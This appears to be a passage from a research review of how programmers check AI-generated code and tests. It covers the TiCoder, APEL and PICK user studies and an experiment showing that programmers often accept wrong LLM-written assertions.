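An agent can also take over the checking. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, asked ten experienced developers to add features to an unfamiliar application with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The developers could run the researchers' 136 tests but could not read them. Qiao and colleagues grouped the developers by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain it afterwards. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time running tests themselves. One developer asked for such checks in 29.5% of prompts and wrote code that passed 112 tests, but said afterwards, "I didn't really look at any files."

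One of those groups contained only that developer, so the pattern is at most a reason to investigate further. Agents may discourage people from testing, or people who dislike testing may hand it to agents. The case does show that code can pass most of a demanding test suite even when the person responsible for it has no idea how it works. That person would find it hard to think of an input the tests have missed.

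Broader collections of anecdotes and recordings also show that developers often check code lightly. In *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' accounts, 36% of 132 reported quality practices amounted to skipping checks, often by doing no more than running the code, and 29% were manual testing or editing. *Vibe coding* (2025), which analysed videos of programmers at work, found that they read AI-written code quickly and paid attention to function calls and the model's comments, so the participant who believed the comment about ties was apparently not unusual. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), developers rarely write tests before prompting, and tests are instead generated along with the code.

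### When cheap execution helps

Running code helps most when the code is hard to read and the result is easy to judge. LEAP's pandas task came close to this. It relied on library functions that many participants did not know, so they learned little from reading the code. They also treated the task as a one-off job that had to work only on the table they were given. A single run then covers every input that matters, provided the person can recognise the right result.

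Participants with the display spent a median of 14% of their time on the pandas task looking at the suggestions panel, compared with 30% for those without it (p = .02). They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and felt they had performed better. Five of them added small calculations to check the output, such as the average of a few particular cells. Participants without the display had to add print statements to each suggestion and keep track of the results. One of them, who ran all five suggestions, said, "I forgot which ones looked decent."

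The display did not provide the same relief on the bigram task, where most of the effort went into repairing the code. It shows what a program does with the current input but does not suggest a better input or a fix. It also needs a complete program and a small example, which limits its use in large systems.

Huang and colleagues observed a similar trade-off. Three developers working outside their own field let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code, but they closely watched what the program did. Nine working within their expertise reviewed every change. Relying on the program's behaviour makes sense for developers who would not understand the code anyway, but they can miss faults that do not show on the screen.

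In scientists' accounts, how they check code depends a lot on whether an error would be visible. O'Brien and colleagues found that 56 of 100 accounts of making charts mentioned inspecting the chart, and one respondent said of plots, "I probably accept it immediately." Inspection easily reveals a misplaced label, but a chart can look normal even when its data were merged wrongly. To check data-processing code, one scientist made two small mock files for which the answer was easy to work out, and ran the code on those before using it on real data.

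## Choosing among AI-written programs with and without tests

TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two American universities, proposes tests so that users don't have to write their own, and users say whether the tests are right. It also generates several programs and uses those answers to choose which ones to show. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Sarah Fakhoury and four colleagues compared how well programmers picked out a correct AI-written program with and without this help. Their experiment is the closest there is to a direct measure of whether machine-written tests help people choose.

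### How TiCoder narrows the choice

In TiCoder, the user supplies a description in ordinary language and the first line of the function. A language model writes a set of candidate programs from these. To get tests, TiCoder gives the model the same description with an empty function body and an assertion to complete, so the model writes the expected outputs without the candidate programs in its prompt.

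TiCoder then runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly between passing and failing. If the user says the test is right, TiCoder discards every program that fails it. If the user says the test is wrong, TiCoder discards every program that passes it. If the user says the function isn't meant to handle that input, TiCoder keeps all the programs. It can then ask about another test to narrow down the remaining programs, and it finishes by listing the programs that are left and the tests the user approved.

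If a programs pass a test and b programs fail it, the splitting score is

score = min(a, b) / max(a, b)

or 0 if a and b are both zero. An even split scores 1. A test that every program passes scores 0, because approving it would discard nothing.

One task in the experiment asks for a function that checks whether a text consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by a single underscore. Fakhoury and colleagues use it to illustrate the score with three candidate programs. The version below simplifies the inputs but keeps the same pattern of passes and failures. Program A wrongly accepts capitals and extra words, program B wrongly accepts extra words, and program C is correct.

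| Proposed test | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aa_bb" returns true | passes | fails | fails | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb_cc" returns true | passes | passes | fails | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb" returns true | passes | passes | passes | 0 |

The first two tests have wrong expected outputs, but they are the ones that help the user choose a program. Rejecting the test with "aa_bb_cc" removes both A and B, while rejecting the one with "Aa_bb" removes only A. The two tests get the same score because TiCoder scores them before the user answers, and either answer to either test removes at least one program. The correct test doesn't help the user choose, though the user may want to keep it for checking later changes.

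TiCoder also ranks the programs by how many of the tests they pass. Before the user responds, A ranks first because it passes all three tests, and C ranks last because it passes only one. In this example, ranking by machine-written tests that nobody had checked would put the worst of the three programs first.

The score ignores programs that crash on a test. For a function that counts zeros in a list, one model produced 80 distinct programs, and the highest-scoring test used an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, for a score of 8/11, or 0.73. But the reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was that the function isn't meant to handle one, and the question eliminated no programs. A more serious problem is that the score favors only tests on which the candidates disagree. If they all misread the request in the same way, no test can separate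 them on that point, and the score won't lead TiCoder to ask about it.

### Fifteen people and three tasks

The experiment had 15 participants, six from industry and nine from academia. During a video call, each completed three tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems for beginners. Besides the underscore function, participants saw programs for finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, and programs for finding the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers.

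Every task had five candidate programs. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model current in 2023, had written four faulty ones, and the fifth was the collection's own solution. The faults were therefore the model's real mistakes, not ones the researchers had planted. Participants had 15 minutes to say whether any program was correct and, if so, which. They could copy and run the programs but could not edit them or change the request.

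Each participant used a different assistant for each task:

- One showed all five programs in random order, with no tests.
- One first showed two tests and asked whether each should pass or fail. It then removed the programs that disagreed with the answers.
- One showed the same two inputs without the expected outputs and asked the participant to supply them. It then removed the programs that returned anything else.

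The researchers chose each test so that one or two of the five programs failed it. A participant who answered both questions correctly therefore then chose from the remaining three or four programs, and could still view and run the tests.

The researchers paired assistants with tasks in a Latin square, a rotation that uses every assistant on every task equally often. One participant might judge the underscore programs without tests, the missing-number programs by approving tests, and the product programs by supplying outputs. The next participant would use the same three assistants, each shifted by one task. With 15 participants, five people used each assistant on each task, so a strong programmer or an easy task raises the results of all three assistants equally. The design doesn't remove carryover. If people took ideas from the tests into a task without them, the assistants would look more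 alike than they are.

| Mean result | No tests | Approve or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0 to 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Participants were right significantly more often when they approved or rejected tests than when they had no tests (p = 0.001). The other differences in correctness could be due to chance, as could the differences in time and confidence. Answering two extra questions did not visibly slow people down, and both kinds of question reduced mental load (p = 0.007 for approving and 0.012 for supplying). At least some of the correctness figures are probably estimates from the statistical model, because with 15 attempts per assistant, 0.84 would mean 12.6 successes.

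The load score adds up five ratings, including confidence, and the published averages fit best if low confidence counts as load. In that case, about 2.4 of the 17.5 points by which approving tests reduced the load come from the rise in confidence and are not a separate benefit. Most of the reduction came from lower ratings for mental demand, effort and stress. People who supplied outputs were as confident as people who approved tests but succeeded less often. The experiment is too small to show that their confidence was misplaced.

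*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) says the TiCoder study found that 15 professional developers judged AI code correctly about twice as often with the system, which Lahiri helped design. The ratio matches the study's averages, but most of the participants were academics, and each average comes from 15 attempts.

The mistakes people made when they were not given tests resemble those in the experiments on self-written tests. On the underscore task, three participants who were not given tests failed, and each picked a different program. One ran nothing. The other two wrote their own tests, but neither thought of an input that exposed the fault in the program they chose. On the product task, two participants who were not given tests ran only some of the programs, starting from a guess about which was right. Time spent had almost no correlation with correctness (r = 0.016), although one participant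 who traced every program by hand before running it got all three tasks right.

### A shorter list or better judgement

TiCoder's users had two advantages over people without tests. They had seen example inputs with results, and they had fewer programs to choose from. The second would raise the success rate of someone who knew nothing about programming. A blind guess among five programs is right 20% of the time, among four 25%, and among three 33%. (If "none of these" counts as a further option, the figures are 17%, 20% and 25%.)

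Blind guessing therefore explains at most 13 of the 44 percentage points between the averages. But the participants weren't guessing blindly, and a shorter list can also help people who have some idea of the answer. Suppose that without tests 40% choose the correct program and the other 60% split evenly among the four faulty ones, 15% each. If two faulty programs are removed and people choose among the rest in the same proportions, the share who choose correctly rises to 40 / (40 + 15 + 15), or 57%. If only one is removed, the share rises to 47%. On these assumptions, the shorter list explains between 7 and 17 points of the gain.

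The calculation would give a different result if most people without tests had chosen the same faulty program and the tests had removed it. TiCoder could then have produced nearly the whole gain without anyone judging the programs better. The reported mistakes suggest otherwise, since people without tests who failed the same task chose different programs. The small number of attempts is a bigger problem. An observed rate of 40% in 15 attempts is compatible with a true rate of 55%, and with that rate the same calculation gives 71% for the shorter list alone. Chance could explain the remaining gap between 71% and 84%.

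Besides shortening the list, the tests seem to have helped participants understand what the program was for, which is useful even to someone who must still judge five programs. In the product task, participants without tests had trouble with the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence". One asked whether it meant multiplying just two neighbouring numbers, and could ask this clearly only after making up a list of four numbers as an example. Participants who had seen tests used those as their examples.

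However, seeing the tests and the shorter list of programs did not always lead people to the correct one. On the product task, everyone who used either form of TiCoder answered the test questions correctly. Everyone who had approved or rejected the tests then found the correct program, but two of those who had supplied the outputs did not. Each group had only five people, so this difference may be due to chance.

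An experimenter would need two more groups to separate the two advantages, one that sees the shortened list without any tests and one that sees all five programs with the tests beside them. Fakhoury and colleagues had neither group, so their result supports the whole procedure, including the automatic removal of programs, but is weaker evidence that seeing the tests helps by itself.

### Approving an expected output and supplying one

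Seeing the expected output can help developers judge a test correctly, as in the missing-number task. In one test, the input is the list 1, 2, 4, 6 and the expected output is 0. Everyone who saw both correctly approved the test. When the assistant hid the expected output and asked participants for it, about half answered 0 and the rest answered 3, the first number skipped within the list. Those who answered 3 had overlooked that the count starts from 0, and their answer removed the correct program from the list of candidates.

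The people who approved 0 may have done so for different reasons. Some will have worked out the answer themselves, others may have taken the 0 as a hint to reread the description, and a few may simply have agreed with what they saw. We can't tell these people apart by their approvals alone, because someone who approves everything also gets a correct test right. The approvals therefore don't show that people are better at checking an expected output than at producing one. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the model had written 3 as the expected output, people might not have caught the mistake. This is a serious possibility, since about half of the other group arrived at 3 without any prompting.

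In the underscore task, both of the model's tests wrongly required the function to return true for texts that break the rule. One of these texts was "Hello_world", which contains a capital letter. Everyone who saw the tests rejected them. Of the five people who had to supply the result for "Hello_world" themselves, apparently four wrote false and one wrote true.

So people did not automatically accept the machine's suggestions. But these wrong expected outputs were about as easy to spot as they can be. The function can return only true or false, so anyone who decides that "true" is wrong knows the right answer, and the description explicitly mentions lowercase letters. Five people judging two such tests cannot show how often people would miss a wrong number or a wrong list. In the larger experiment on assertions, programmers recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones.

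"Wrong" here also means only that a participant's answer didn't match the intention the researchers had fixed in advance. A real user who wanted the first gap inside the list would be right to answer 3, and TiCoder would then find the program that does this. Lahiri gives a similar example with a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person may want to keep a single 2 and another may want to remove both. Only the user knows which result they want, and showing them a concrete case is a quick way to find out.

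A newer experiment also found that people do better when they choose an answer than when they produce one. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) present Socrates, a tool that gives users multiple-choice questions about what a program should do. For instance, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record? Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of such questions correctly. When they instead had to supply the correct output for a given input, as earlier tools require, they were correct 64.1% of the time (p < 0.001). Average answering times were similar, at 48 and 56 seconds.

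Barnaby and colleagues' percentages are close to TiCoder's 0.84 and 0.64, but they count correct answers to questions, while TiCoder's figures refer to whole tasks. The two kinds of question in their study also differed in content. In the tasks on editing and searching photographs, students who supplied outputs had to find every relevant person or object in a picture, while the multiple-choice version described the scene in words. The gap between the two kinds of question was more than 30 percentage points in those tasks and seven in the tasks on tables.

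One clear advantage of multiple choice over asking whether a single test is right is that people inclined to agree can't agree with every option, so they have to compare them. On the missing-number task, a question offering both 0 and 3 would at least have made people notice that there was something to decide. But multiple choice works only if the right answer is among the options. In the experiment it always was, because the researchers made sure each set of candidate programs included the intended one. A model that has misread a request may not produce the intended program at all.

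### When the user's answer is mistaken

The more often TiCoder proposes wrong expected outputs, the more its results depend on the user's ability to reject them. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier account of the system, reports that the first test shown matched the intended behaviour in 61% of MBPP problems and 73% of problems in HumanEval, another collection of small Python problems. With the models of that time, users therefore needed to reject the expected output in about a third of first tests. Newer models write better tests, but TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree, and a model's expected outputs are probably least reliable on those inputs too.

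To test TiCoder on a larger scale, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a program that answers without mistakes by checking each test against the reference solution. With GPT-4, a single approve-or-reject question raised the share of problems where the first program on the list was correct from 67% to 82% on MBPP and from 61% to 76% on HumanEval. Weaker models had more room to improve. With CodeGen2.5, a small open model, the share on MBPP rose from 28% to 50%.

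In the simulation, supplying the output always beat approving or rejecting, because it gives the system more information. For GPT-4 on MBPP, asking for one output raised the rate to 85%. Judging by the averages, the human participants did better when approving or rejecting. Real people, unlike a perfect user, sometimes work out the wrong output, and TiCoder then treats it as correct. The researchers describe the simulated gains as an upper bound and recommend letting people skip questions they are unsure about.

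A system can also treat answers as evidence that may be mistaken. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, did this for database queries written in the language SQL. Their tool, APEL, gives every candidate program a probability. After each answer r to a question about input i, it updates the probability of program s:

new p(s) ∝ old p(s) × p(r | s(i))

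The last factor is the chance that a user would give this answer if s were correct. Suppose one right and one wrong program start out equally likely and users answer correctly 90% of the time. One mistaken answer cuts the right program's probability to 10%. Two later correct answers that distinguish the two programs raise it to 90%. TiCoder would have deleted the right program after the mistaken answer.

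APEL's questions can reveal faults that are hard to see in the code. One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned the names that appeared on both lists. In a database where Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, it returns Alice, although neither student has both pets. A person who has never programmed can tell that this answer is wrong.

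Eleven non-programmers used APEL to choose queries for 240 requests. Their pooled answers led to the correct query 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the model's own first choice. The database experts who had written queries for these requests also scored 75%. Two of the researchers had used APEL to help determine the correct answers, which may have slightly favoured it. No group chose among the queries by reading them, so the experiment shows that people can select programs through examples but does not measure how much the examples help.

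The size of an example strongly affects how easily a user can judge it. Zhong and colleagues had APEL search for databases on which the candidate programs gave different results, then delete as many rows as possible. In a trial with simulated users, all the databases for one request together contained ten rows on average. The sample databases that came with the requests had about 33,000 rows, too many to check a result against by eye. TiCoder's score does not measure how hard a test is to judge, so it may favour an input that divides the programs perfectly but is too hard for the user to judge.

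### Passing tests on a single program

TiCoder's users chose from a list of programs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how developers decide whether to accept a single program. Developers usually face that decision when they ask an assistant for code today, and the program often comes with passing tests.

The programs left on a TiCoder user's list all fit the user's answers to the same two questions, but two or three of them were still faulty. Participants who had approved or rejected tests usually avoided the faulty ones. The answers gave them no reason to prefer one listed program over another, because every program on the list fit those answers. Users could also see from the list that several different programs can fit the same answers, which is a good reminder to keep checking. Someone with a single program gets no such reminder, and may take the fact that it passed as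 a reason to accept it.

TiCoder's users also judged each test before it had any effect, whereas the code may have passed supplied tests before the developer reads them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* raises the related objection that tests are no longer independent evidence when AI has written both the tests and the code. The correctness score also counts picking a faulty program the same as wrongly deciding that none was correct, so it doesn't give the detection rate among passing programs. The break-even point for supplied tests depends on that rate.

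No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have randomly varied whether people saw passing tests for the same AI-written programs. *Plausible Is Not Enough* compares eight closely related studies of how people trust, check and review AI-generated code, and none varied whether people saw tests.

The closest experiment is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 participants worked on Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code with a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes code that visibly failed them. Participants readily recognised the faulty code when the checks failed, but when the defect passed, they often missed it and were still highly confident. Some made only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

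Passing checks may have reassured people, but the silent defects may also have been harder to find. A failure message also helps people, whether or not a pass misleads them. Unlike the mammography research, the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group that worked on the same defects without seeing the checks pass.

Some developers say they rely on passing tests instead of reading the code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them from one technology company. Several treated a pass as a sign that the code was correct and used failures to decide what to look at. One had the agent run the tests and show the results because that was easier than going through the code. Another was willing to treat the code as a black box, but only if people reviewed the test cases and took full responsibility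 for them. That condition is close to what TiCoder requires of its users. The interviews can't show how often this approach lets a faulty program through.

Other developers report more caution. In the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 239 practitioners said they were less ready to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was sufficient, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. The two groups may differ because the survey asked about reviewing proposed changes to a shared code base, while the interviewees were mostly describing work they had given to their own agents. People may also report a stricter standard in a questionnaire than they follow when busy.

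*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the evidence given to AI models as they judged whether the same set of a coding agent's changes solved the problem. With structured but unverified evidence, the models caught more faulty changes but also rejected more correct ones, so they may only have become more likely to reject any change. With results from the official tests, five of the six models caught more faulty changes and rejected fewer correct ones, and two classified all 122 changes correctly. However, the official tests settled whether a change was correct, so a model only had to trust the results. Judging a faulty program is harder when it passes incomplete tests, and human reviewers may respond to the evidence differently than models do.

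An experiment with people would have to be much larger than TiCoder's, which had 15 attempts per assistant. Suppose people recognise 60% of faulty programs when they see no tests and 45% of the same programs when they see tests pass. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 170 independent judgments of faulty programs in each condition.

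## Judging whether a machine-written assertion is right

Supplied tests only help someone who can tell a good test from a bad one. Participants in the TiCoder study rejected the wrong expected outputs they saw, but those were few and easy to spot. In July 2026, Zhanna Kaufman, Adithya Murali, Yuriy Brun and Madeline Endres published *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, which tested the same ability on 52 assertions, half of them wrong.

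The assertions were postconditions, which are conditions that a function's result must meet for every input. For a sorting function, a unit test might check that the list 3, 1, 2 comes back as 1, 2, 3, while a postcondition would require any list to come back in ascending order.

### An assertion that looks right

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the postconditions for an earlier study of the HumanEval problems. Kaufman and colleagues kept 26 functions for which the models had produced both a correct and a logically wrong postcondition, and left out any that were trivial or very long. A postcondition is wrong if it fails on at least one result that the function's description allows.

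Eighty-six Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, each took a ten-item online survey. Each item showed a function, its description, one postcondition and usually a comment explaining the postcondition in English. Participants said whether the postcondition was correct, how fully it captured the function's behaviour and how confident they were. The researchers told them to assume the function itself was correct.

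One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. With the variables renamed, the correct assertion about its result was this:

```python
assert (all(x in first and x in second for x in result)
        and result == sorted(set(result)))
```

The wrong one was this:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
                         if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
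```

The wrong assertion keeps the elements of the first list that also appear in the second. It fails to remove repeats, although its count seems to rule them out, because it counts how often an element appears in the result, not in the first list. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a list with a single 1. Since 1 appears once in the result, the assertion keeps both 1s from the first list and compares the result with 1, 1, so it fails on a correct answer. It passes on both examples in the function's description because neither repeats an element in its first list.

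For one function, 92% of the participants who judged the correct assertion approved it, but only 10% of those who judged the wrong one rejected it. This was the widest gap for any function.

Across all functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the wrong ones (p < 0.001). The odds of a right judgement were 2.94 times as high for a correct assertion as for a wrong one. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and no higher when participants were right than when they were mistaken.

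Participants rejected about half of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones, whereas a coin toss would have rejected half of each. In signal detection theory, their pooled answers give a sensitivity of 0.62 and a criterion of 0.33, a moderate leaning towards acceptance. Someone with the same sensitivity and no leaning would judge about 62% of each kind correctly. The leaning therefore explains part of the low detection rate, but participants were also not very good at telling correct assertions from wrong ones.

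The leaning towards acceptance did not hold for every function. For a function about matching brackets, 82% of people rejected the wrong assertion and only 18% approved the correct one. Perhaps people were judging how natural an assertion looked, which would usually lead them to accept it but could also lead them to reject a correct assertion that looked odd.

### The same pattern without language models

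Kaufman and colleagues set out to study comments, and noticed the gap between correct and wrong assertions during their early analysis. This finding deserves some suspicion because it was unplanned, but two older experiments support it.

Staats, Hong and colleagues, in *Understanding User Understanding*, took their assertions from Daikon, a tool that monitors a program as it runs and proposes rules that held every time. Thirty Korean students, working from printouts, each classified between 84 and 127 rules for one of three Java classes. Depending on the Java class and the group of students, they misjudged on average 9% to 32% of the correct rules and 26% to 59% of the wrong ones. Kaufman and colleagues' figures of 26% and 51% fall within these respective ranges.

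One incorrect rule that students tended to miss concerned a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first to come out. A method returns the top item, or the special value null if the stack is empty. Daikon generated the rule that the result is null exactly when the stack is empty. This is wrong because a user can put null on the stack as an item. The rule matches how people expect a stack to behave, so it doesn't prompt them to look for the exception.

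Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether formal specifications guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed the team to lose. They were right 45% of the time. They were right more often than not about valid specifications, but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. They were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

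Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI has written, or that seeing that a logical statement is wrong is harder than confirming that it is right. The older experiments favour the second explanation, since no language model wrote their rules or specifications. To reject a general rule properly, a person needs a case that breaks it. Someone who can't think of one can't easily tell whether none exists or they have missed it, so it is easier to accept the rule.

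Experience made little difference. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions improved accuracy, and Staats and colleagues found no strong link between accuracy and grades or years of programming. In the robot experiment, familiarity with formal methods helped, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

### What an approval is worth

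Suppose a model writes 100 assertions and 80 are correct, though the real share varies a lot with the model and the task. If people judge them as they did in the survey, they approve 59 of the 80 correct assertions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. About 85% of the approved assertions are then correct, compared with 80% before review.

In general, if p is the share of assertions that are correct, the share among those approved is

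0.739p / (0.739p + 0.51(1 − p))

An approval therefore multiplies the odds that an assertion is correct by about 1.45 (0.739/0.51), and a rejection multiplies them by about 0.53 (0.261/0.49).

| Correct before review | Correct among those approved | Correct among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 47% | 25% |
| 50% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 85% | 68% |
| 95% | 96% | 91% |

The top row uses a measured value from *DeCon* (2025), which reports that more than 62% of the assertions four earlier models wrote for HumanEval were wrong. The 50% row matches the survey, where half of the assertions were wrong by design.

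When 80% of assertions are correct, people reject 31 out of 100, including 21 correct ones. They judge 69 correctly, whereas someone who approved everything without reading would be right about 80. This comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. A model can easily replace a correct test that was rejected, but a wrong test that stays can send a developer looking for a bug that isn't there. Still, participants spent more than a minute and a half on an average item, so reviewing 100 assertions at that pace would take nearly three hours and leave ten wrong ones in place.

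If people still approved 74% of the correct assertions, they would have to reject 84% of the wrong ones for 95% of the approved assertions to be correct. Even when 85% of approved assertions are correct, a developer who approves five has only about a 45% chance that all five are correct, assuming the errors are independent.

The calculation assumes that people detect the same share of errors no matter how rare errors are, but they may become less watchful when nearly everything they see is correct. The Daikon experiment used more natural proportions, with 65% to 83% of the rules correct. Applied to its averages, the same calculation shows that 93% of the rules approved by graduate students judging a matrix class were correct, compared with 70% for undergraduates judging the stack. Each group had at most seven members, but the spread suggests that 85% is neither especially high nor especially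 low.

### How people reached their verdicts

Participants who accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who rejected one took 123. With correct assertions, accepting took about as long (103 seconds) as rejecting (108). Taking longer may have helped people find errors, or people who had already noticed something may have spent the extra time making sure.

Think-aloud sessions with ten other programmers give some support to the second possibility. Each judged five assertions while describing their reasoning, and Kaufman and colleagues identified five strategies:

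- comparing each clause of the assertion with the function or its description
- following the data through the assertion step by step
- trying an example on which the assertion should pass
- looking for an example on which it fails
- going by intuition

Participants used failing examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong. In 14 of those, another strategy had already made them suspect an error, and they used the example to confirm it. They seldom looked for a failing example when the assertion seemed fine, which is the only time an example can reveal an unsuspected error. On the common-elements function, comparing clauses raises no suspicion, because the wrong assertion appears to have one for each part of the description. A missing clause is much easier to notice. One participant rejected an assertion about whole numbers simply because it never checked that the numbers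 were whole.

Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. People may have resorted to intuition when an assertion was too hard to work through, so it may not have caused the mistakes. The researchers had picked the five functions for their unusually large or small gaps in the survey, so the error rates do not describe assertions in general.

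### Comments

Models often explain an assertion in a comment, which a reader might hope to check instead of the logic. Kaufman and colleagues compared having no comment with four kinds of comment: exact ones, which meant the same as the assertion, and ones that were stricter, looser, or stricter in some ways and looser in others. For the common-elements function, a looser comment included that the elements appear in both lists and are in order, but left out that each appears only once.

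The researchers predicted in a preregistered plan that comments would help, but they found no overall improvement in accuracy, even with exact comments. People took longer on average with a comment (105 to 115 seconds) than without one (94 seconds), so they presumably read the comments.

Looser comments seem to have done some harm. Participants who saw them were less accurate than those who saw exact comments (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037), and more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005). The evidence for higher confidence is stronger. The researchers compared three kinds of poor comment with exact ones without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the accuracy result would not be significant after a standard correction. Accuracy was also lower with looser comments than with none (54% against 63%), but the researchers report this difference only as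 an anecdote. A looser comment may reassure people because it is easy to read and true, though incomplete.

Siu and colleagues found a similar result. They presented each specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree, and the format made no detectable difference to accuracy.

Comments did help people answer questions about AI-generated code in an experiment reported in *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026). Their system has GPT-5.1 write a C program and assertions about it. Software then searches for runs that break an assertion, checking up to five passes through each loop, and the system turns the assertions for which it finds no such run into comments. Workers hired online answered ten multiple-choice questions about such programs, either with or without the comments, with at least 20 people per group for each question. Those who saw the comments were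 more accurate on eight of the ten questions. On a question about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy was 40% without the comments and 100% with them.

The two findings are compatible. Wu and colleagues based each question on a fact stated in one of the comments, so readers could often find the answer there. The comments had also passed a mechanical check, so trusting them was reasonable. Kaufman and colleagues instead asked people to find errors in the assertion itself, and even a comment that accurately describes a wrong assertion only restates the error in English. Wu and colleagues warn that a few verified facts may lead users to believe the whole program is correct, but did not test whether this happens.

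### Correct assertions that check too little

A wrong assertion fails on correct results, so its main harm is that it rejects good programs. An assertion that is correct but incomplete is a bigger risk for people who rely on tests to stop bad programs, because faulty programs can pass it.

For example, the correct assertion about common elements requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, but it doesn't require every common element to appear in the result. The wrong version doesn't require this either. A function that always returned an empty list would pass the correct assertion, and so would one that returned only the smallest common element. The 92% who approved this assertion were right that it is correct, even though it accepts these incomplete results.

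Incomplete assertions are apparently common. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies of test oracles. An oracle is anything that determines whether a program's output is right, such as an assertion. The failure these studies report most often is an oracle too weak to catch the bug it should.

Participants rated correct assertions as more complete than wrong ones (an average of 2.66 against 2.35). For correct assertions, their ratings rose slightly with an independent score based on how many faulty variants of the function each assertion catches. The correlation was only 0.18, so Kaufman and colleagues seem generous in concluding that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. A developer who used such ratings to choose the strongest tests would do only a little better than one who chose at random.

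### Are unit tests easier to judge?

No published experiment appears to have repeated the survey with ordinary unit tests. People would probably do better with them, because each test concerns one case. For example, a test might give the function the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] and expect a single 1, which most programmers could check in their heads. To judge the postcondition, they have to consider every possible pair of lists.

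*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, offers some evidence that concrete cases are easier to judge. The study compared people who chose directly among regular expressions, which are compact patterns describing sets of strings, with people who used a tool called PICK. PICK works much like TiCoder, but its users judge whether individual strings should match. Each group had 50 people. Two groups used PICK, and one of them could also see the patterns.

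| Pattern to find | Choosing directly | With PICK (two groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's with b in every even position | 22% | 60% and 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% and 84% |
| Valid dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% and 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% and 58% |

The gains on the first and third patterns were clear, while those on variable names could be due to chance. On the pattern of a's and b's, 19 of the 50 people who chose directly picked an expression that matches only words of even length. The word "aba" exposes the mistake, but they had to think of it themselves. The result on dates is harder to interpret because the right outcome was to eliminate every candidate. In a companion experiment on rules about who may access what, PICK's users were two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate every candidate, even though one was right.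 Some of the improvement on dates may therefore have come from PICK's users being more willing to reject candidates.

People checking a supplied test see the output the machine expects, but PICK's users do not. Mistakes in machine-written tests are usually in that expected output. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests written by GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on six collections of problems. It traced about 80% to 91% of the errors to the expected output and the rest to the input.

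The survey probably made the task easier than it is in practice by letting participants assume that the function was correct, so they could check the assertion against the code. A developer with a new AI-written program can't safely do this, because the code and the test may match only because they contain the same mistake. But developers usually know what they want better than a participant who has just read a stranger's description, and they can run the test and look into any failure.

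The age of the models affects how many wrong assertions people meet more than how well they judge each one. Kaufman and colleagues expect their results to hold for newer models because they studied human understanding, not the models' abilities. But they picked functions on which the models had made plausible mistakes, and newer models should make fewer of these on such short problems. Newer models still make errors on harder material. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and two other recent models on writing formal specifications for C programs. GPT-5.5 wrote many more specifications that the checking software could process, and more that made faulty programs fail verification, but only about a third of these matched the requirements.

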